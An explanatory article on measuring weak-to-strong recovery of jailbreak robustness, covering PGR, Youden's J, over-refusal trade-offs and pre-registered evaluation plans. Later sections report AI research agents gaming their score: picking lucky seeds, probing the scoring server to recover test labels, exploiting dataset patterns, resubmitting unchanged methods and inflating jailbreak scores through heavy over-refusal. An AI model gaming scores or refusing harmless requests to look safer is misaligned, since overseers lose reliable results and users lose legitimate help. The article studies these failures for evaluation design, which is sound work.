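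The weight on the harmful side can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues tested three successive training stages of Tülu 3 on disguised requests. The stages refused 99%, 90% and 94% of the harmful requests and 79%, 61% and 48% of the harmless ones. This isn't a weak-to-strong experiment, but one can set the first stage at 0 and the last at 1 and treat the middle stage as the student. The PGR on harmful requests alone is then (90 − 99) / (94 − 99), or 1.8, although the middle stage refused the fewest of them. The PGR on harmless requests is 18/31, or 0.58. J rises from 0.20 to 0.29 and then 0.46, so the PGR on J is 0.35, which is a fair description of the middle stage. The weights are −0.19 on the harmful PGR and 1.19 on the harmless one.

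The gap in J can be zero or negative even when the attack gap is wide. If correct labels lower the ASR by 20 points but also raise over-refusal by 20 points, the gap in J is zero, and it is negative if over-refusal rises by more.

### One student and several verdicts

Here is an invented example in which the ceiling is safer than the weak supervisor but over-refuses more.

| | Weak | Student | Ceiling |
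|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 60% | 42% | 40% |
| Over-refusal rate | 10% | 45% | 20% |

The same rates give very different PGRs depending on the scoring method. The last row weights a successful attack ten times as heavily as a wrong refusal.

| Quantity compared | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 60% | 42% | 40% | 0.90 |
| Over-refusal rate | 10% | 45% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Youden's J | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.40 | −1.7 |
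| Harmonic mean | 0.554 | 0.565 | 0.686 | 0.08 |
| ASR with over-refusal raised to 45% | 36.7% | 42% | 27.5% | −0.58 |
| Cost, 10 × ASR + OR | 6.10 | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.76 |

The attack PGR of 0.90 is correct, since the student has made 18 of the ceiling's 20 points of improvement against attacks, but it measures only attack resistance.

The over-refusal gap is negative, so a higher PGR means a worse result. The ceiling refuses 10 points more of the look-alikes than the weak supervisor does, and the student refuses 35 points more, which gives a PGR of 3.5.

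On J, the weights are 20/10 and −10/10, so the recovered fraction is 2 × 0.90 − 1 × 3.5 = −1.7. The student gained 18 points against attacks but lost 35 on harmless requests, a net loss of 17, while the ceiling had a net gain of 10. The student's J is 0.13, close to the 0 it would get by refusing at random.

The harmonic mean gives 0.08 because it penalises imbalance. The student's safe rate and answered rate are 58% and 55%, and the weak supervisor's are 40% and 90%. The student has the lower ordinary average (56.5% against 65%), but the penalty lowers the weak supervisor's score by almost 10 points and the student's by practically nothing. The student therefore scores about one point higher. This result is hard to defend, since the student seems to have become more balanced mainly by getting worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

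The row with matched over-refusal compares the student with a weak supervisor that also refuses 39% of all requests at random. That supervisor would refuse 45% of the look-alikes, as the student does, but its ASR would be 36.7%, lower than the student's 42%. Weak-to-strong training has therefore done worse here than adding random refusals to the weak supervisor. When random refusals are used to match over-refusal, the PGR is −0.58 at any chosen over-refusal rate of at least 45% and below 100%.

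The cost-weighted PGR can be almost anything, depending on k.

| Importance of a successful attack relative to a wrong refusal (k) | PGR |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8.7 |
| 1 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| Attacks only | 0.90 |

With k = 1, this is the PGR on J. The student is better than its supervisor only if k is above 35/18, or about 1.9. At k = 1/3, the ceiling scores worse than the weak supervisor, so the 8.7 is another reversed score.

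The ceiling does better than the student on both rates, so it ranks higher for every positive value of k. Comparing the two rates doesn't rank the weak supervisor against either of the other models. The ceiling's advantage in ASR could be due to sampling error, since the 2-point difference is less than half a standard error with 200 attacked requests per model. The 25-point difference in over-refusal is about six standard errors with 250 look-alikes. The data therefore support the claim that the student refuses more harmless requests than the ceiling, but they don't show that it resists attacks any better.

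The PGR on J is also much less certain than the attack PGR. At these sample sizes, the 20-point gap in ASR is 4.1 times its standard error, but the 10-point gap in J is only 1.7 times its standard error, so Fieller's interval for the PGR on J has no finite limits. The evaluator can report the 17-point fall in J from the weak supervisor to the student, which is 2.8 times its standard error, without dividing by the gap in J.

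These scores differ because the ceiling is safer partly because it refuses more requests, including harmless ones, and each method gives those extra refusals a different weight. The attack PGR ignores them. If the ceiling were better than the weak supervisor on both rates, the methods would still give different numbers, but they would differ much less on whether the student was an improvement.

### Measured trade-offs

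Such ceilings are probably common. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models in 2024 and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refused toxic prompts and how often it refused harmless look-alikes. System prompts that asked for helpful and safe answers raised both rates, by amounts that varied between models. GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the look-alikes, while Mistral-large refused about 20% more and 10% more. If those are percentage points, the same kind of instruction lowered J by about 0.20 for GPT-3.5-turbo and raised it by about 0.10 for Mistral-large.

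Later data suggest a weaker link. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 models from 0 to 100 on jailbreak robustness and on willingness to answer benign requests, with higher being better on both. The correlation was −0.39, with an interval from −0.54 to −0.20, so a linear fit on one score explains only about 15% of the variation in the other. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Cui and colleagues, who used plain toxic prompts and a look-alike set selected for being hard. *SSP-Bench* again reports a strong link on freshly generated prompts across 24 models. A trade-off clearly exists, but its size depends on the prompts.

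Here are five of the models from *aiXamine*. The last two columns follow from the published scores.

| | Jailbreak robustness | Answers benign requests | J | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 94.4 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 47.8 | 94.0 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

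Qwen3.5-27B is ahead of GPT-5 on J but behind it on the harmonic mean. Gemini 3 beats Llama3.3-70B on both scores, though only barely on the harmonic mean, and none of Qwen, GPT-5 and Gemini beats another on both. At the top of this table, greater resistance to attack does seem to come with less helpfulness. But Llama is far easier to break than Gemini without being more helpful, so many models could improve one rate without worsening the other.

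Training can improve the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In plain text, Tülu 3's successive training stages cut refusals of harmless requests from 45% to 16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 100% to 96%. Its developers had added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data for this purpose. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the weak supervisor would have to label these requests correctly, and they may be the hardest for it to label.

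Newer model versions don't always have a higher J. Weidener and colleagues found that J fell by 65% from earlier versions of Claude Opus to Opus 4.7, which was no better at detecting the high-risk prompts. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models (0.787) but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The high-risk prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't clearly right. J here measures how differently a model treats the risk levels more than it measures safety.

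*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested filters that decide whether a prompt should reach a chat model. The LlamaGuard filters were at the opposite extreme, letting through 97–99% of harmless prompts but catching only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. Their J is at most about 0.21, little better than the 0 scored by a filter that blocks nothing.

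The over-refusal results in these comparisons are probably more reliable than the attack results. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, scores from two judge models from different developers had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. A judge that measures ASR imprecisely shrinks the attack gap, which gives over-refusal too much weight in J.

### Choosing a score, and whether to use a single one

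J is the best combined score for comparing labelling methods if its gap is clearly positive, because it gives no credit for refusing regardless of content. It works best when the harmful and harmless requests have the same format. The harmonic mean is popular for ranking finished models, where a collapse on either rate should disqualify a model, but a PGR based on it can rise when a student becomes more random.

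A developer deploying a model should use cost weights, since only the developer can estimate how many attacks and how many harmless look-alikes the product will receive. A fixed over-refusal rate suits filters with a threshold. A general claim that one training method is better than another is safest when that method does better on both rates, with an interval reported for each difference.

A strong argument against using any single number is that it can give the same score to models that suit different users. J is 0.40 for a model with an ASR of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 50%, and also for one with an ASR of 50% and an over-refusal rate of 10%. A medical helpline and a service that answers anonymous chemistry questions would choose differently between them. In *aiXamine*, Deniz and colleagues ranked their top 15 models by nine properties under six sets of priorities, such as those of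 a hospital or a coding assistant. More than a quarter of the pairwise rankings reversed between one set of priorities and another. No formula can fix this, because users have different priorities.

The reply is that a team that trains twenty students and keeps one has already weighed the two rates against each other, even if it never wrote down the weights. With two separate scores and no rule for combining them, it can also emphasise whichever came out better. Fixing a single score in advance prevents that, and automated searches over training methods need one.

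Both arguments seem right, but for different stages of the work. A single score is useful for choosing between students during development, if the team sets the weights before seeing any results. The published result should include all six rates so that readers can calculate any of the scores and apply their own priorities.

If a report needs a headline figure, the attack PGR with a condition attached is easier to understand than a combined score. The evaluator states beforehand how far the student's over-refusal rate may exceed the ceiling's, for example by 5 points, and reports the attack PGR as a success only if the student stays within that margin. The student in the example exceeds it by 20 points, and the student that refuses everything exceeds it by 75, so neither the first student's attack PGR of 0.90 nor the second's of 3 would count as a success. The ceiling's over-refusal rate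 also needs a limit, because if the ceiling refused nearly everything, the student could too and still stay within the margin.

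## A full evaluation from raw counts to report

Suppose a team has trained a student on a weak supervisor's labels and wants to publish how much attack resistance the student recovered. The figures in this example are invented. The team trained each of the three models once and tested each on 300 harmful requests and 300 benign look-alikes.

The team ran two attacks. The template attack wraps each harmful request in a public jailbreak template and allows one attempt. The adaptive attack allows 50 attempts per request, and an attacking model rewrites the prompt after every reply. Before running either, the team decided to count compliance as success and to calculate a PGR only where the ceiling gap is at least 5 points and more than 1.96 standard errors.

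| Out of 300 | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, template attack | 180 | 135 | 120 |
| Requests broken at least once, adaptive attack | 297 | 294 | 291 |
| Look-alikes refused | 30 | 54 | 45 |

People read every response the judge flagged and excluded false alarms from the counts. They also labelled a sample of unflagged responses and found that the judge missed about the same share of successful attacks on each model, so the team makes no further correction. The team kept only the totals, so it treats the three samples as independent, which probably makes its intervals a little too wide.

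### The template attack

The attack success rates are 60%, 45% and 40%. The ceiling gap is 20 points with a standard error of 4, so at 5 standard errors it easily passes the team's rule. The PGR is 15/20, or 0.75, with a 95% Fieller interval from 0.40 to 1.19.

With this interval, the team can claim that the student recovered at least two fifths of the gap, but not that it recovered half. The team also can't claim that weak labels did worse than correct ones, because the student's rate is 5 points above the ceiling's, which is only 1.2 standard errors.

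The student scores 1 − 45/60 = 0.25 (interval 0.13 to 0.36) when measured against the ideal of zero successful attacks. The team reports this next to the 0.75 to remind readers that the attack still works on nearly half of the requests.

If each model's rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval around 0.75 would widen to between 0.23 and 1.51. The team has no repeated runs, so it can't estimate that variation and limits its claim to these three models.

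### Refusals of harmless requests

The over-refusal rates are 10% for the weak supervisor, 18% for the weakly supervised model and 15% for the ceiling model. Because the ceiling model over-refuses more than the weak supervisor, the team reports "no PGR, ceiling gap −5 points" instead of the 1.6 that the formula would give.

Youden's J is 0.30 for the weak supervisor, 0.37 for the student and 0.45 for the ceiling. The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is 0.15, or 3.1 standard errors, so the team can calculate a PGR on J. The PGR is 0.07/0.15, or 0.47, with an interval from −0.27 to 1.20. The student's gain of 0.07 is 1.4 standard errors, so the team can't conclude that the student's extra resistance outweighs its extra refusals when both count equally.

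To check whether the student just refuses more of everything, the team adds random refusals to the weak supervisor's responses until its over-refusal rate matches the student's 18%. The supervisor's attack success rate would then fall to 54.7%, still almost 10 points above the student's. That difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so random refusals probably don't explain the whole improvement.

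The team had also required that the student's over-refusal rate exceed the ceiling's by no more than 5 points. The measured excess is 3 points, which passes, but its interval runs from −3 to 9 points, so the true excess could well be above the limit. If the measured excess stayed at 3 points, the team would need about 2,600 look-alikes per model for the interval to exclude 5.

### The adaptive attack

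The adaptive attack succeeds on 99%, 98% and 97% of the requests. The ceiling gap of 2 points is below the team's minimum and is only 1.75 standard errors. Normal approximations are also poor this close to 100%, so the team uses an exact test to compare the 3 requests the weak supervisor withstood with the 9 the ceiling withstood, which gives a p-value of 0.14. The team therefore reports the three rates and no PGR.

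The formula would have given 1/2, or 0.5, a respectable score for a student that withstood 6 requests out of 300.

### The report table

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, template attack, 1 attempt | 60% (180/300) | 45% (135/300) | 40% (120/300) | PGR 0.75 (0.40 to 1.19) |
| Same attack, against zero successes | 60% | 45% | 0% (ideal) | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.36) |
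| Over-refusal rate, plain look-alikes | 10% (30/300) | 18% (54/300) | 15% (45/300) | no PGR, ceiling gap −5 points |
| Youden's J, template attack | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | PGR on J 0.47 (−0.27 to 1.20) |
| ASR, adaptive attack, 50 attempts | 99% (297/300) | 98% (294/300) | 97% (291/300) | no PGR, ceiling gap 2 points (1.75 standard errors) |

Under the table, the team names the judge and its version, the success criterion, the attacker model, the training recipe of the ceiling and the number of training runs. It then writes a conclusion of three sentences:

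A one-attempt template attack succeeded on 45% of requests against the student and 60% against its weak supervisor. This reduction is 0.75 of the one the ceiling model achieved with correct labels (95% interval 0.40 to 1.19). But the student also refused more harmless look-alike requests than its supervisor (18% against 10%), and we found no clear gain on a score that counts both kinds of error equally. An adaptive attack with 50 attempts broke all three models on at least 97% of requests, so we report no recovery score for it.

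The results don't support a general claim that weak labels produce nearly the same robustness as correct ones. The point estimate suggests this for one attack, but under the other attack no model was robust at all. *Position* (2026), a paper about state-of-the-art claims, likewise objects to broad claims based on narrow evidence from leaderboards, though not to small evaluations themselves.

### Agents that were told to raise PGR

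The team in this example calculated its scores once. Researchers who calculate PGR hundreds of times and keep whichever changes raise it will get high scores that are harder to interpret. The clearest published case is Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods and judged the results by PGR.

Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel in separate sandboxes. They could share findings on a forum and exchange code. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, so the study measured accuracy and involved no attacker. The researchers removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. To score a method, an agent sent its test set predictions to a remote server, which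 returned the PGR. Agents could submit predictions any number of times.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 is hard to take at face value because submissions were unlimited. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Trying the methods on other tasks is a fairer test. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking maths solutions and 0.47 on checking code, two tasks the agents had not used to develop it. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results worse on code. The researchers allowed themselves to retune each method's settings for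 the new tasks, but not to change the method.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out the base model's preferences well enough, and they tested only this one idea, so the methods may still work at that scale. The agents probably found real improvements, but the 0.97 comes from one dataset and one pair of models.

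### How the agents exploited the score

Some agents found ways to raise PGR without improving weak-to-strong training. One way was to train the same method with many random seeds, keep the model that scored best on the test set, and use it to train the next generation of models, so that each round built on the luck of the previous one.

The invented data show how much luck can raise the PGR even without later generations. Suppose the team retrains its student 20 times and tests each version on a fresh set of 300 requests, and every version has a true attack success rate of 45%. The measured rates vary with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the lowest of the 20 will be about 39.6% on average. If the team reports only that student, the PGR rises from 0.75 to about 1.02, although none of the 20 is safer than the original.

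Agents also recovered test labels from the score. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one of them and submitted again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was correct. For instance, with 1,000 test questions and a ceiling gap of 20 points, one more correct answer raises PGR by 0.001/0.20, or 0.005, which is easy to see when nothing else has changed. The agents used this method on the five answers they were least sure of.

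Other exploits used patterns in the data. On the maths task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. On the coding task, agents identified which language model had written each solution and which models tended to be right, or ran the code against tests.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so it argues that they don't invalidate the results. But none of the researchers had predicted the exploits, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

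More recent models also cheat, at very different rates. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

Looking up labels wouldn't work the same way for attack success rates, because the evaluator attacks the model itself instead of scoring submitted answers. Picking seeds would work just as well. Refusing more requests is even easier, and there is direct evidence of this from agents that optimized jailbreak scores.

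### What happened when agents optimized jailbreak scores

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten problems, including jailbreaks. They measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that was closed, which has the same form as PGR with an ideal ceiling.

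In one experiment, three teams of eight agents trained Phi-4-mini to resist jailbreaks, and each team saw its score on only one public benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the distance to a perfect score on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team hadn't optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

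The researchers also set a limit on over-refusal in advance. On HarmBench, the methods that broke this limit closed 80% of the distance, compared with 29% for those that met it. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the limit required at least 58%. Without the limit, the models that refused the most would have had an advantage on the leaderboard.

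The main experiments gave better results. They scored each method by a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which dropped to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Optimizing a score can therefore produce real improvements, but the score needs to cover several attacks, and some tests need to stay hidden during optimization.

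Chen and colleagues also made each agent write up its method before training and froze the text, so that no agent could change its explanation to fit the result. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that the best of about 150 scored methods has an inflated score even if nobody cheats.

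Checking for problems afterwards probably isn't enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimization pressure leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer who sees only the finished table is unlikely to notice that it shows the luckiest of 20 students. A plan written beforehand at least gives the reviewer something to compare the table with.

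### Choices to fix before the first run

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) finds problems at every stage of a safety evaluation: the dataset, the automated attack, the generation of responses and the judge. At each stage, the evaluator can also improve the score by changing the method after seeing the results. The next table applies such changes to the invented data, where the method fixed in advance gave a PGR of 0.75 for the template attack and no PGR for the adaptive attack.

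| Choice | Change after seeing the results | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling recipe | Train five equally good ceilings and keep the one that measures worst | about 0.90 |
| Attacks | Average the success rates of the two attacks | 0.73 |
| Budget | Allow five template attempts per request instead of one | 0.59 |
| Judge | Use a judge that counts a tenth of the weak supervisor's failed attacks as successes | 0.79 |
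| Exclusion rule | Drop the 5-point minimum and accept a gap that is significant at the 90% level | 0.50 for the adaptive attack |
| Joint score | Choose between J, matched over-refusal, the harmonic mean and a 10:1 weighting | 0.47, 0.60, 0.70 or 0.73 |

(The row for the budget assumes that attempts are independent and that all requests are equally easy to break.)

The team should specify in its plan the training data, settings and number of versions to train for both the ceiling and the student. An unlucky training run for the ceiling can raise the score almost as much as a lucky one for the student, so the team should also state whether it will average several runs or use separate requests to choose one.

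Averaging the two attacks barely changes the score, but it hides the attack that broke nearly everything. The plan should list the attacks and say that each will be reported in its own row. For an adaptive attack, it should fix the attacker model, its instructions and the number of attempts, but not the prompts. Keeping one attack hidden from whoever trains the student also seems wise.

The plan needs to state the judge's exact model version, the success criterion and the number of responses that people will check. The version matters because a provider may update the model between two runs, and different judges would then score the student and the ceiling.

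The exclusion rule decides whether the adaptive attack gets a PGR. At the 90% level, a gap only has to exceed 1.64 standard errors, so the gap of 1.75 standard errors passes. The resulting score of 0.50 has a 90% interval from about −0.7 to 5.2, but a reader who sees only the score would think the student had recovered half of the gap against a strong attacker. Chen and colleagues avoided this kind of choice by using only the untrained model's results to select benchmarks, so no trained model's result could affect the selection. They kept a benchmark if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, with at least 25 scorable samples.

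The joint score leaves the most room for choice, because all four versions in the table are defensible. A limit on over-refusal also needs a fixed reference model. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the lower end of its over-refusal interval was above the upper end of the untrained model's. If the invented team used this rule with the weak supervisor as the reference, it would have to reject its student, because the student's interval starts at 13.7% and the supervisor's ends at 13.4%. With the ceiling model as the reference, the student would pass comfortably.

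Rules like this also let real losses through when samples are small. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the similar capability check rejected a method only if a capability score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, in several cases by around 10 points, but every method passed. Anthropic adds that the accepted methods may have damaged capabilities that nobody measured. A team that cares about a 5-point loss should state that margin and choose its sample size to match.

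A team that fixes its plan in advance can still correct mistakes it finds later, rather than publish a score it knows is wrong. It might discover that its ceiling model stopped training too early, or that 20 of its harmful requests are actually harmless. The team can apply the correction to all three models and report both the planned and the corrected score, with the reason for the change.
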